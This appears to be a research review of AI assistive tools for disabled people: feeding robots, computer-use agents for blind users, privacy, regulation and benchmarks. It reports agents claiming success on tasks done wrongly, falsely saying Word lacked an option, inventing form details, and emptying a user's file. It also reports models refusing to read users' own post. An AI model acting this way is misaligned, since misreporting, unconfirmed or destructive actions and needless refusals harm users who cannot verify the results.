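Two people with motor impairments used WAFFLE at home with the FEAST robot. Each ate six pieces of fruit alone and six with other people, and both found the timing appropriate. The woman preferred it to her carers, who sometimes offered her food while she was talking. Both had used FEAST before, and their conditions match those of its two co-authors, so the same people probably took part in both home studies.

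Testing first with people who can push the arm away is sensible because it is safer. Such a test can show that the sensors work and that the robot pauses when someone talks. But straps that limit a healthy person's movements don't reproduce spasms, a weak cough or the irregular chewing of someone with nerve damage, all of which could change the signals the model relies on. Wu and colleagues note that the people who most need robotic help are the least represented in existing data.

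The home test shows that the method can work for two disabled people. It did not compare the method with an alternative, and it was far too small to show how often the method fails. Even if all 24 bites had succeeded, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 12%, which would mean three or four failures in a 30-bite meal.

### When a hidden person does the robot's work

A researcher used a button to move the robot towards the 14 people who supplied WAFFLE's training data, but eight of them believed it was fully autonomous. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" test. It can show how people respond to a robot that works well before anyone has built one, but not how reliably software would do the hidden person's job.

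Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) also used a hidden operator in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and bringing them to a seated person. The robot drove and gave notifications by itself, but a person controlled its arm remotely. The participants said how fast the robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it was doing.

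Participants gave their preferences in three ways. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and commenting freely took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Choosing between pairs of settings would have required 153 choices, and participants completed only about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. Commenting was much less tiring than choosing between pairs, but almost any method would be less tiring than a task that long. Compared with the questionnaire, participants found commenting less mentally and physically demanding, but their average effort and frustration were slightly higher. The researchers attribute the higher effort and frustration to one person who was exhausted from the pairs.

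Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the comments into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching from the side. Three occupational therapists judged that the rules were safe and matched what people had asked for. But the team never ran the rules on a robot, and someone who is comfortable with a speed on video may feel differently when a real arm moves towards them.

### Eating out

Restaurants are harder than homes because they are noisy, crowded and unfamiliar. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026), six people who need some help with eating used an AI image generator to make storyboards of a restaurant meal with a robot. The study shows what people want from such a robot, but no robot fed anyone, so it doesn't show how well one would work.

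The participants wanted several ways to give commands, since they might be too tired for buttons or the room might be too loud for speech. They wanted the robot to say little. One suggested "just beep", and another wanted coloured lights to show what it was about to do. They also wanted help with more than feeding, such as raising a glass for a toast or serving from a shared dish. They disagreed about whether the robot should have a personality. One participant suggested that a carer at the table could correct the robot when it misunderstood, but this would work only if the carer came along.

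### Sharing control of a wheelchair

The man who fed himself at home shared control with his robot. It did the routine movements, and he took over when it had trouble. Powered wheelchairs can work similarly. The user steers, and software slows the chair or corrects its course near a wall or doorway. This could help someone whose tremor makes it hard to steer straight.

The participant used the feeding robot in his wheelchair on three of the five days. He said he would have become frustrated if the robot had kept repeating a failed movement without letting him take over, which suggests that wheelchair users may also want to choose how much the software does. But his experience was with a robot arm, and a wheelchair that wrongly corrects its user's steering moves the user's whole body, possibly into traffic or down a step. Wheelchairs that share control with the user therefore need their own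 tests with people who drive a wheelchair every day.

### A robot or a carer?

In the campus test, the median time per bite ranged from 1 minute to 2 minutes 26 seconds, and the longest time was for an earlier, slower version of the robot. People without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds. The researchers did not time carers, so the test doesn't show how much slower the robot is than human help. The home user estimated that eating a meal himself took three times as long, but said, "I'm not going to be frustrated while I eat". He also imagined keeping a plate beside him all day and having the robot feed him a bite every half hour, without feeling guilty that someone was waiting for him.

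Some people are very uncomfortable having another person feed them. The other man who helped design the robot died before the home trial. For a long time, he had eaten only when his mother fed him. A robot could give such a person more privacy, but it also points a camera at their face, and VoicePilot used OpenAI's online services to process what people said. Researchers were present at the home meals, so these trials could not show what it is like to eat alone with a robot.

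The robot also creates work for carers, who have to cut the food into pieces, position the arm and the emergency button, refill the plate and pick up whatever falls. In the home trial, researchers did much of this, so it is unclear how long it would take a carer on an ordinary day. One carer said that when the man was in a hurry, they did not have time to set up the robot and had to feed him themselves. The man thought that would be reasonable if set-up took too long, and he expected to use the robot for some meals but not all. It suited a relaxed dinner of pizza better than a rushed breakfast, and it could not yet handle ramen.

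## Can an AI agent operate a computer for a disabled user?

Computer-use agents can complete many short, simple requests, but they are not yet reliable. When eight blind people used one for three weeks, it fully completed only about half of their commands. People who cannot see the screen also have trouble telling whether an agent has finished the job, stopped halfway or chosen something they did not want. Hardly anyone has tested these agents with people who have limited movement or cognitive difficulties.

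### Read, choose, act, check

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) presents OLLA, a research prototype of an agent that operates a Windows computer. Suppose a blind woman asks it to give her Word document narrow margins. OLLA takes a screenshot and collects the list of buttons and menus that Windows supplies to screen readers, with the name, type and position of each. It sends both to a vision-language model, along with her request and a record of the latest steps. The model chooses one action, such as clicking "Layout". OLLA carries it out, plays audio feedback and checks the screen again for changes. The cycle repeats for "Margins" and "Narrow", until the model outputs "done".

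An AI agent could save screen reader users a lot of searching. In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind and low-vision screen reader users doing the same 60 tasks on Windows, such as moving a file or making a chart. The sighted people averaged 73 actions and 92 seconds per task. The screen reader users averaged 179 key presses and 211 seconds, and 72% of their key presses only moved them from one place to another. All the sighted people managed to record a selected area of the screen by dragging the mouse, but none of the screen reader users could do it, as it required keyboard shortcuts they did not know.

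For people with limited movement, how much time an agent saves depends on how long it takes to make the request. In the *Morae* field study (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a typical request was about ten words long. Someone who types with their eyes at six words a minute would need more than a minute and a half to write it, and a switch user at two words a minute would need five minutes. That is worthwhile for filling in a long form but not for pressing one button. Dictating is faster if the software recognises the person's speech.

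### Three weeks with OLLA

Eight blind screen reader users, aged 24 to 68, installed OLLA, which ran on GPT-5, on their own computers and tested it for three weeks. The results don't cover people with low vision. The participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 programs, most often Word and Excel. The researchers encouraged them to give at least ten commands a day, so some may have been experiments rather than things people needed to do.

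Four annotators worked out the steps each command required and judged whether the agent had completed them. The researchers then ran the same commands on four other models.

| Model | Completed | Partly completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| UI-TARS | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% |
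| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

The gap between GPT-5 and Claude was not statistically significant. The comparison may also favour GPT-5, because some participants stopped requesting tasks it had repeatedly failed. GPT-5's success rate ranged from 65% in Calculator to 35% in OneNote, a note-taking program.

A command counted as partly completed if the agent got at least one necessary step right. In these cases GPT-5 completed 68% of the steps on average. Partial completion can leave the user worse off than if the agent had done nothing, because the user has to find out what changed in the document and then either finish the job or undo it.

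Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the newest model in the comparison. More capable models released since then would probably complete more of these commands, but published tests with disabled users do not yet cover them.

### The margin that Word supposedly lacked

Agents could set narrow margins in Word because "Narrow" appears as soon as the Margins menu opens. Custom margins take more work because the agent has to open a separate window from that menu and fill in several boxes. In one case, the agent never found this window and reported that Word had no matching option. In others, it chose "Normal" or "Narrow" instead of entering the measurements the person had asked for.

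A sighted person could open the menu and see at a glance that the first report was wrong. A blind person who did not know this part of Word might believe the report and give up. If the agent chose "Narrow" and reported success, she would have to find the margin settings herself and read the numbers to discover the mistake, which is most of the work she had asked the agent to do.

Kodandaram and colleagues sorted the failures by type. The percentages below are shares of GPT-5's 597 failed attempts, and one attempt could involve several types of failure.

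| What went wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to use a control that was not there | 24.6% | It looked for password protection under the wrong tab |
| It did not find an option behind a menu or window | 21.4% | Custom margins |
| It followed a familiar procedure instead of the screen | 17.1% | It went to the Review tab to add a comment, although the button was on the Home tab |
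| It chose a common option despite the request | 11.4% | It inserted the first pie chart on offer instead of a 3D one |
| It lost track of where it had been | 10.2% | It created a new Excel sheet but could not return to the previous one |
| It failed to carry work from one program to another | 7.4% | It copied a chart in Excel but did not paste it into Word |
| It got a formula or cell range wrong | 5.9% | It wrote an incomplete formula for an average |

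Agents also had trouble finishing tasks. One created the required Excel sheet but did not register that the task was complete and kept adding sheets. Another followed the steps for saving a document as a PDF but never pressed the final Save button. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues repeatedly saw the same omission in their own tests. The blind and low-vision people they recorded habitually repeated an action or listened for confirmation before moving on, which guards against this omission.

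### An agent without a mouse

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also gave their 60 tasks to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. It first worked normally, then with the keyboard only, as most screen reader users do, and finally with the screen magnified to 150%.

| Who did the tasks | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision people | 85% | 211 seconds |
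| Agent working normally | 78.3% | 325 seconds |
| Agent with keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 seconds |
| Agent with magnified screen | 28.3% | 1,072 seconds |

Even in its best condition, the agent was slower than the BLV participants, although a user could do something else while it ran if it did not need watching. Each attempt cost about $17 on average across the three conditions. The agent's 78.3% result is well above the OLLA results, but the two studies used different models and tasks. The researchers in this study also wrote detailed instructions and started every task on a tidy computer, while OLLA worked from people's own wording.

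With the keyboard only, the agent could see the whole screen but could not use the screen reader's speech. It often kept typing into the wrong window after a new one had opened. After a mistake, it tended to start over, whereas the BLV participants usually repeated only the last step. With the magnified screen, the button it needed was often just out of view, and it could not work out which way to move. The 28.3% for this condition is doubtful, because the paper also reports that the agent completed only two of the 60 tasks, which would be 3%.

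These low scores may not matter if an agent does the whole job by itself, because it then has no need to imitate assistive technology. A blind person who wants a folder compressed gains nothing when the agent presses Tab fifty times to reach a button it could have clicked. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues accept this, but argue that agents are still too slow and inaccurate to work unsupervised, so users need to be able to follow what they are doing and take over. Imitation is also useful for tasks such as teaching someone keyboard shortcuts or testing whether a program works without a mouse.

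However, users can follow an agent that doesn't imitate them. OLLA operates buttons directly and still gives audio feedback after every action. The user needs to be told accurately what has changed and where the keyboard focus is now (the part of the screen that will respond to the next key).

### Supervising an agent without seeing the screen

A sighted person can watch the pointer move, notice that the agent has opened the wrong product page and take the mouse. A screen reader mainly announces whatever has the keyboard focus, so it may give no useful information while the agent clicks elsewhere. To take over, a screen reader user first has to find out which window is open and what the agent has filled in. Someone who uses magnification may be looking at one corner of the screen while the agent works in another.

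Operator, an agent that OpenAI launched in 2025, ran the web browser on a remote computer and sent the user pictures of it. Participants in a test by Peng and colleagues found Operator easy to instruct, but they could not explore those pictures with their own screen readers to check the result.

An agent's report that it has completed a task is not a reliable sign that it did the task correctly. In a field study, Peng and colleagues gave four people, two totally blind and two legally blind, an agent running on GPT-4 for a week. The agent reported 484 tasks as complete, but the researchers judged only 189 of them (39%) to be correct. This count is strict because it excludes 75 tasks in which several options fitted the request and the agent picked one without asking. Including those raises the figure to 55%.

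When the researchers went through such cases with the participants, almost none had realised there was a choice. One participant had asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent chose one of several at the same price without mentioning that others had different flavours or better ratings. This kind of error is especially hard to catch because the product in the basket matches the request.

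A newer product had similar faults. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (Colazzo and Anzillotti, 2026) describes a May 2026 observation of a 31-year-old computer engineer using Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, by voice for the first time. He is blind in one eye and has very little sight in the other, and normally enlarges the screen and inverts its colours. Comet filled in a form on a government website with invented details, without asking him to confirm them. On a shopping site, it chose a product's configuration without telling him there were options.

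Comet also gave no sound while it was working. During one long wait, the engineer knew it had not crashed because he could see a coloured animation around the page and knew that such systems can be slow. A blind beginner would have had neither clue. The engineer liked how naturally he could talk to Comet and was optimistic about such browsers, but this was a single session with an expert.

### Pausing when there is a choice

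Peng and colleagues built Morae, an agent that stops when the user has a choice to make, such as which sparkling water to buy. At every step, Morae's model generates questions, such as whether several products match the request or whether a necessary detail is missing, and answers them from what is on the screen. If there is a choice, Morae collects the details the user needs to decide, plays a sound, and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader. It also makes a clicking or typing sound as it acts, and the user can ask a second model to check the result.

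The researchers tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. On those tasks, Morae stopped at the right moment more often than Operator, succeeding on 65.6% compared with 50.8%. On tasks that required no pause, Morae succeeded on 44.8% and Operator on 55.5%, partly because Morae sometimes stopped unnecessarily. Overall, Morae succeeded on 55.2% of tasks and Operator on 53.1%.

Morae's lead over Operator depends on half the tasks containing a choice. In the field study, only about a third of the feasible requests were ambiguous. At that proportion, Operator would be slightly ahead, 54% to 51%, if the success rates stayed the same.

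All ten blind or low-vision participants still preferred Morae to Operator. They tried nine tasks with each agent and completed an average of 5.5 with Morae and 3.9 with Operator. With Morae, more of their choices matched what they wanted, but tasks took longer, at 129 seconds each compared with 87 for Operator. One participant was happy to let an agent carry on by itself but expected others to want more pauses. Peng and colleagues suggest that an agent should learn how cautious each user is and stop more readily before a payment than before scrolling down a page. An OLLA participant similarly said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

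An agent that speaks also has to limit how much it offers at once. In *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2026) had 12 Korean adults shop by voice with Operator. All had lost their sight after birth and were blind or nearly blind. They could comfortably compare at most three products by ear, and they wanted to hear the name, price and rating first. All 12 asked for popular products and summaries of reviews. Some asked which colours go together, or wanted a more exact description than "grey".

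Participants repeatedly asked the agent to confirm an item before putting it in the basket, because they couldn't look back at what it had said. But if the agent has made a mistake about a product, its confirmation repeats that mistake. Shopping by voice was also easier in the study than it would be at home, because a researcher typed their words to avoid speech recognition errors, and nobody paid for anything.

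People who tried the phone assistant *Insight* (not the walking app of the same name) completed tasks faster than with Android's screen reader, but wanted to be able to interrupt it. These testers may not have been blind, since the paper leaves long-term use by "real BVI users" (blind and visually impaired people) to future research.

### Guidance instead of action

Some people would rather do the task themselves with help. One OLLA participant wanted to know where he was, what the options were and what to do next. Another hoped to learn the steps and do the task alone next time.

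*From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes AskEase, an add-on for the free screen reader NVDA. The user presses a shortcut and asks a question, and AskEase sends GPT-5 a picture of the screen, details of the current window and relevant pages from the program's manual. The reply is a numbered list of keyboard steps, which the user can move through without leaving the document. If a step doesn't work, AskEase checks which keys the user pressed and what the screen reader said, then suggests another way.

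Twelve blind people each tried four unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel, two with AskEase and two with their usual tools, mostly chatbots and search engines. Within 20 minutes, they completed an average of 1.5 of the two tasks with AskEase and 0.5 with their usual tools. They also reported less effort and frustration with AskEase. The chatbots often gave mouse instructions, and only two participants had told a chatbot that they used a screen reader or asked for instructions that did not depend on sight.

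However, guidance is slow. The six people who finished both tasks with AskEase took between 14 and 20 minutes. Its first answer is also often wrong. Two of the researchers followed its instructions with the display turned off, and they completed only 18 of 45 tasks with the first set of instructions and another 25 after asking for more help. AskEase sometimes invented shortcuts or menu items, which people usually notice when they can't find them. Mistakes in a formula are much harder to spot, and one participant received an Excel formula that referred to the wrong cell.

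One participant, a programmer, chose as his usual tool an AI coding agent, which edited the spreadsheet for him. It finished both tasks in under eight minutes without his opening Excel, while with AskEase, which guided him instead, he finished only one in 20 minutes. However, the coding agent also emptied his Excel file, and he could continue only after making another copy by hand.

### Who is missing from the tests

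Step-by-step guidance is little help to someone who has difficulty pressing the keys. People with limited movement might benefit most from an agent that operates the computer for them, but there seems to be no published study in which they used one. Peng and colleagues mention people with limited movement and people with cognitive disabilities only as groups for whom Morae would need to be adapted.

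The results for blind people may not apply to people who can see the screen but cannot use a mouse. They can watch the agent and may notice a wrong choice immediately. They would need a way to stop it quickly, perhaps with a single switch, and an easy way to undo its actions. Pauses for input would also be more of a burden for them, because a form that takes a screen reader user a few key presses could take a switch user several sweeps of the highlight.

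For people with cognitive difficulties, the closest evidence comes from older people who were not chosen for any diagnosis. In *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people in China, aged 59 to 84, what they would like an agent to do on their phones. The researchers collected 249 requests in the participants' own words and tested agents on them.

Most requests were very short, and 19% were indirect. For example, one person said, "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it," instead of asking the agent to raise the volume. Another 13% depended on what was on the screen, such as a request to block "this number". Agents did substantially worse on requests like these than on the explicit instructions developers normally test with. The tests allowed only one instruction per task, so the person could not clarify a request as they could with a human helper, who would have asked which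 number they meant.

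## What do users risk in privacy, choice and continuity, and who is answerable?

Disabled people often have to show an AI company things that others keep to themselves, such as bank letters and medicine labels. In a US survey, few respondents would choose AI over a human reader for sensitive text if a company received the pictures. Users also depend on companies that can refuse a request, change a product or withdraw it. The main rules on accessibility and AI do not clearly make anyone answerable when a general chatbot gives a disabled person a wrong answer.

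### What the camera shows the company

A blind person who reads a bank letter with an app often sends a photograph of it to a company's computers, which a sighted reader doesn't need to do. Hanuschock and Silverman report that, among blind and low-vision users of AI description in the American Foundation for the Blind's 2025 survey, 93% used it to read text, 78% to describe scenes and 76% to find out details of objects, such as what is in a can. Over a few months, such pictures could reveal someone's income, illnesses and relatives, as well as the inside of their home.

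A photograph may also contain things the user did not mean to share. Someone who photographs a pill bottle may not see that a credit card or a child is in the frame, so they don't know to crop the picture. Glasses with a camera record other people in the room.

Other assistive tools collect different information. SpeakFaster processes the words of the user's conversation partners, who never chose to use it. A computer-use agent may send a model pictures of whatever is on the screen.

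But doing without AI doesn't guarantee privacy. The usual alternative is to ask a relative, neighbour or paid helper to read a letter, and that person may remember what it says. According to a summary on the website A11y Paradise, many participants in one study preferred AI to human help with pregnancy tests and mammograms because they could take in the result alone. By contrast, two blind or low-vision people interviewed for *AI and Accessibility*, a white paper from the US consumer electronics trade association CTA, used AI glasses to read post and recipes but hesitated to use them for medical or financial documents without human help.

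### Who would choose AI for a private document?

The survey asked users of AI description to choose between AI and a human reader for sensitive information. If the tool did not save or share the images, 60% preferred AI. If it shared them with a technology company, 17% of disabled users and 28% of non-disabled users preferred AI.

Blind and low-vision users gave almost the same answers as disabled users as a whole. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Privacy Concerns*, an earlier chapter on the same survey, puts them at 60% and 16%. It gives 55% and 21% for sighted users, who were therefore nearly as reluctant to share images, which suggests that the caution isn't specific to sight loss. The 55% doesn't quite fit the later report's 60% for all disabled users, possibly because the two reports excluded different respondents.

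People gave these answers about imagined situations, and they may act differently when a letter arrives and nobody is there to read it to them. The question also left out a common arrangement, in which a company processes the picture on its own computers and promises to delete it. Whether users would treat that as private probably depends on whether they believe the promise.

Many respondents did not trust AI with their information. Across the whole survey, 55% thought AI was less private than working with humans, and 16% thought it was more private. For technical support that involved an account number, 75% of disabled respondents wanted a human. People worried about hacking, targeted advertising and companies training models on their data, and some pointed out that nobody can take back leaked information. One respondent to the questions on AI description was less concerned about privacy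 because "all of our data is out there anyway", and complained more about hallucinations.

Hanuschock and Silverman found that both disabled and non-disabled respondents most often rated privacy and independence as equally important, and they reject the common assumption that disabled people will happily trade privacy for access. Disabled respondents did lean slightly less towards privacy, perhaps because they had more independence to gain.

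Hanuschock and Silverman recommend tools that process images on the user's own device, with an easy way to switch to online processing. A model small enough to run on a phone will often be less accurate than the largest online models, so users may have to choose between privacy and accuracy. Hanuschock and Silverman also want chatbots to explain within the conversation how the company uses people's data. At present, users usually have to look for this in a privacy policy, and *Understanding How to Inform Blind and Low-Vision Users about Data Privacy* (2023) describes such policies as hard to find, long and full of legal jargon.

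### When the tool refuses to describe something

Companies also try to protect privacy by making models refuse some requests. Suppose a blind woman photographs an envelope and the model withholds the address because it is personal information. The address may be her own, and anyone who handled the envelope could already read it. Refusing doesn't keep the address from the company, which already has the photograph. The woman still needs the address, so she has to show the envelope to someone else. One man had the same problem when VisionPal refused to read his post.

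Blind testers of Be My AI objected in 2023 when OpenAI's model blurred or left out faces. The summary on A11y Paradise reports a similar complaint, that filters which avoid mentioning race, gender or skin tone make descriptions less useful to blind users. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that companies not censor descriptions or captions without the user's consent. One sighted respondent with a physical disability accepted parental controls but wanted to be able to have "virtually any photo described", including photos that AI had declined to describe because of adult content.

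The privacy argument against letting an app name strangers from their faces is that the people photographed have not agreed to it. With such an app, anyone could photograph a woman on a train and find out who she was. The company could not limit the feature to blind users without making them prove their disability.

A sighted passenger can see a stranger's face, hair and clothes but not her name. Equal access is therefore a strong reason to describe her appearance but only a weak one to identify her. Whether to state her race or gender is less clear, because a model has to infer them and can be wrong. It could describe only her skin tone and clothing. The privacy argument for withholding information is weakest when users want to read their own post or hear a description of a family photo.

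### When a service changes or closes

OpenAI decided to blur faces, although the testers were using an app from Be My Eyes. An app built on another company's model can change for its users even when the app's developer has changed nothing.

A company can also withdraw a product. In 2023 Microsoft discontinued Soundscape, a free iPhone app that used 3D sound to tell blind people about the streets and landmarks around them. Microsoft published the code, which let other developers build replacements. Replacing an app that relies on a large online model would be harder, because someone would have to keep paying to run the model. Some assistive hardware, including some commercial feeding robots, has also disappeared.

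Even an update that improves an app can cause trouble, because what people have learned about the app's mistakes may no longer be true. The Italian woman who learned the words Alexa required might have to start again, perhaps with a caregiver's help, if a new version responded to different ones.

Users also risk price rises. Some tools, such as computer-use agents, can be expensive to run, and even if costs fall, a company that now offers a free or cheap service could decide to charge more. Someone who relies on a chatbot to read all their post can't cancel as easily as someone who uses it for convenience, and may have to pay or go back to asking other people. Users can reduce this risk by keeping a second tool and a human contact, and companies could help by giving long notice of changes and letting people export their settings.

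### Losing human help

The survey's clearest evidence about replacing people with AI concerns captions. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people rely on captions most, but many hearing people with other disabilities also use them. Hanuschock and Silverman report that automation is increasingly replacing human captioners. Of the 842 caption users in the survey, 64% thought human captions were better than AI captions, 22% thought they were equally good and 14% preferred AI captions.

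Thirteen of the 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing users (24%) said that a mistake in AI captions had harmed them, compared with 57 of the 473 disabled users who weren't deaf or hard of hearing (12%) and 14 of the 315 non-disabled users (4%). The report gives the second figure as 15%, which doesn't match its own count. One person saw the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. An organisation that switches to AI captions saves the captioner's fee, but the people who read the captions bear the consequences of errors like this.

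AI captions help where nobody would have paid for a captioner, such as in an ordinary phone call with a relative. Whether AI has improved access therefore depends on what was there before. Similarly, when a bank or council adds a chatbot, disabled customers gain another way to get help if the phone line stays open, but if it closes, those who cannot use the chatbot or check its answers lose the help they had.

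### Languages and accents

A blind person who wants to hear a label in Welsh needs software that can read the Welsh text, a model that can answer questions about it and a synthetic voice that can pronounce the answer. A weakness in any one of these can make the tool useless. Models usually learn less about languages with less text and fewer recordings, so speakers of those languages are likely to get worse service. Figures for how much worse assistive tools perform in these languages are hard to find.

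Some AAC users in the American Foundation for the Blind survey asked for better multilingual support. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend offering captions and AAC in more languages and making it easier to switch between them, which matters to people who speak one language at home and another at work. One respondent used captions for video calls with a grandmother who was nearly deaf, but the software had difficulty recognising the grandmother's English. The respondent did not know whether the grandmother's age or her strong southern accent was the reason.

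### European rules on accessibility and manipulation

The European Accessibility Act, a European Union law, requires companies to make certain products and services usable by disabled people. It applies to products that companies put on the market, and services they provide to consumers, after 28 June 2025. The products include computers, smartphones, cash machines and e-readers, and the services include banking, online shopping and parts of passenger transport.

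AI assistants are not on the list, but the Act may cover some indirectly, for example when a chatbot is part of a bank's app. The page where someone buys a chatbot subscription probably counts as online shopping. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million are exempt. Larger ones can avoid a requirement if it would impose a disproportionate burden or fundamentally alter the product, but they must document their reasons. Customers can complain to national authorities or courts, according to European Commission guidance reproduced by EUbusiness.

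The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to disability, age or a person's social or economic situation. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the ban applies only if the system exploits such a vulnerability, materially distorts the person's behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It can apply even if the company did not intend this effect. One of the Commission's examples is a therapy chatbot that takes advantage of people's limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products.

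This ban would seldom apply to an honest mistake. The Commission says that an app which is merely inaccessible does not exploit disability. It also says that incidental hallucinations may fall outside a related ban on deceptive techniques, particularly if the company has warned users and added safeguards and the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive areas such as health. A chatbot that invents a drug dose is therefore less clearly outside that related ban than one that invents a film review, but a single wrong answer still looks very different from the manipulation in the Commission's examples.

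The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2025. About a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement. The Act's separate duties for high-risk systems have been delayed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amendments that made this change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

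### US rules on public websites

People need AI less when the original material is accessible. One survey respondent, for example, might have avoided the AI's wrong answers if the tax forms had been accessible.

In April 2024 the US Department of Justice required state and local governments to make their websites and apps meet version 2.1, level AA, of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's technical standard. Governments serving at least 50,000 people had until 24 April 2026 to comply. Four days before that deadline, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed it by a year.

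| Organisations | Original deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| State and local governments serving 50,000 people or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller governments and special districts | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |
| Bodies funded by the US health department, 15 or more employees | 11 May 2026 | 11 May 2027 |
| Bodies funded by the US health department, fewer than 15 employees | 10 May 2027 | 10 May 2028 |

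The last two rows come from a parallel rule, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026).

The Department of Justice said it had overestimated the staff and technology available to governments. A member of Congress had told it in writing that AI could not yet reliably make large amounts of science and mathematics material accessible without human oversight. Accessibility organisations opposed any delay, arguing that it would disadvantage disabled students and that even complex learning software can be made accessible, especially if developers plan for it from the start. The Department replied that this did not show governments could do the work in time.

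The National Federation of the Blind sued both departments on 21 May 2026, arguing that the delays were arbitrary and broke the rules on public consultation (Jenkins and Vu, 2026). The Justice Department's guide *State and Local Governments* (2026) still listed the new dates in late July.

The rule covers web content that a government provides through a contractor, so it would probably apply to a chatbot that a city licenses for its website. But WCAG's standards are about whether people can perceive and operate a page, so a chatbot could meet them all and still give a blind resident the wrong deadline for a benefit claim.

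### The order against accessiBe

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company misleads its customers. In January 2025 it announced a complaint against accessiBe, which sold an AI-powered plug-in called accessWidget and claimed the plug-in could make any website comply with WCAG. The FTC alleged that this claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. It also alleged that accessiBe had made third-party articles and reviews look independent and not disclosed its connections to the reviewers.

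The FTC finalized its order against accessiBe in April 2025. The company had to pay $1 million and may not claim, without evidence, that its automated products can make any website compliant or keep it compliant. The order doesn't ban the plug-in or require it to work better. Another company might face a similar complaint if it advertised perfectly accurate readings of medicine labels without tests to support the claim. A company that makes no such promise is at less risk, even if its product misreads just as many labels.

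### Who answers for a wrong dose?

A blind man might injure his skin because a general chatbot misread the dose on an ointment. The European Accessibility Act does not list such chatbots, and its requirements concern access rather than correct answers. The AI Act prohibits exploiting a person's disability, but this error would not count as exploitation under the Act. The US website rule applies to public bodies, and the FTC could bring an advertising case only if there had been a misleading claim.

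A user harmed by an AI tool might have a claim under the general law of negligence, contract or defective products. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It could help someone injured by a faulty program, but courts will have to decide when a wrong answer makes a chatbot defective.

The company would probably point to its warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. Such a warning is little use to someone who cannot check the label, and screen readers could not read the warning that Chang and colleagues saw in ChatGPT's live video mode.

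The man would also have to prove what the photograph showed and what answer the chatbot gave. If the tool deleted both immediately to protect his privacy, he would lose his evidence. An app could avoid this by keeping them only on his phone, where he could delete them himself or show them to a pharmacist or lawyer.

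## Do benchmark scores predict what disabled users get?

A benchmark score can be much higher than the accuracy a disabled user gets, especially if the test used clearer photos than they can take. The best of four models identified 98.5% of the products in blind people's clear photos, but only 74.9% in their flawed ones. Many scores also don't reflect how serious each mistake is, and give "I can't tell" no more credit than a wrong answer.

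### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which lets developers compare models quickly and cheaply. To make one about groceries, a team collects photographs, writes a question about each, decides which answers are correct and chooses a rule for scoring the models' replies. The team can fail to account for disabled users at any of these steps.

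A team building a benchmark may collect sharp, well-centred pictures from the web instead of photos taken by people who cannot see the screen. It may ask only what the object is, although a blind shopper may need to know the flavour or whether the food contains nuts. If sighted workers then write "a can of soup" as the correct answer, a model gets full marks for that answer alone.

The scoring rule can hide mistakes too. Many rules measure how closely a description's wording matches a reference text. If a tool describes "a can of sliced pears in juice" as "a can of sliced peaches in juice", six of the seven words match, so the description would score well under a simple rule of this kind. One blind or low-vision person's AI tool did mistake canned pears for peaches, and the difference matters to them because their husband is very allergic to peaches.

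### What 86 people wanted to know about products

That person took part in a survey reported in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026). In March 2025, the researchers surveyed 86 blind or low-vision adults in the United States who used screen readers and regularly used AI to describe pictures. More than 80% had a university degree. About two thirds said they would mostly or always rely on AI alone to read a food label, and 45% said the same of a medicine label.

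Respondents complained most often about descriptions that were accurate but left out something critical, such as the type of beans or the colour of a lipstick. Two thirds of those who answered the question said that taking a good photo was the hardest part. Most needed two or three photos to get the information they wanted. More than half said they rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person.

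Based on these answers, the researchers counted a model's description as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, such as "Great Value light red kidney beans". They accepted small spelling mistakes and synonyms, but not "grilled chicken" for fried chicken.

### 1,859 photos by blind photographers

Blind people took the test photos with the VizWiz app. Researchers have turned photos from the app into public datasets, which are now a common source of realistic test data. In the subset that Garg and colleagues used, five paid workers had captioned each photo and marked flaws such as blur.

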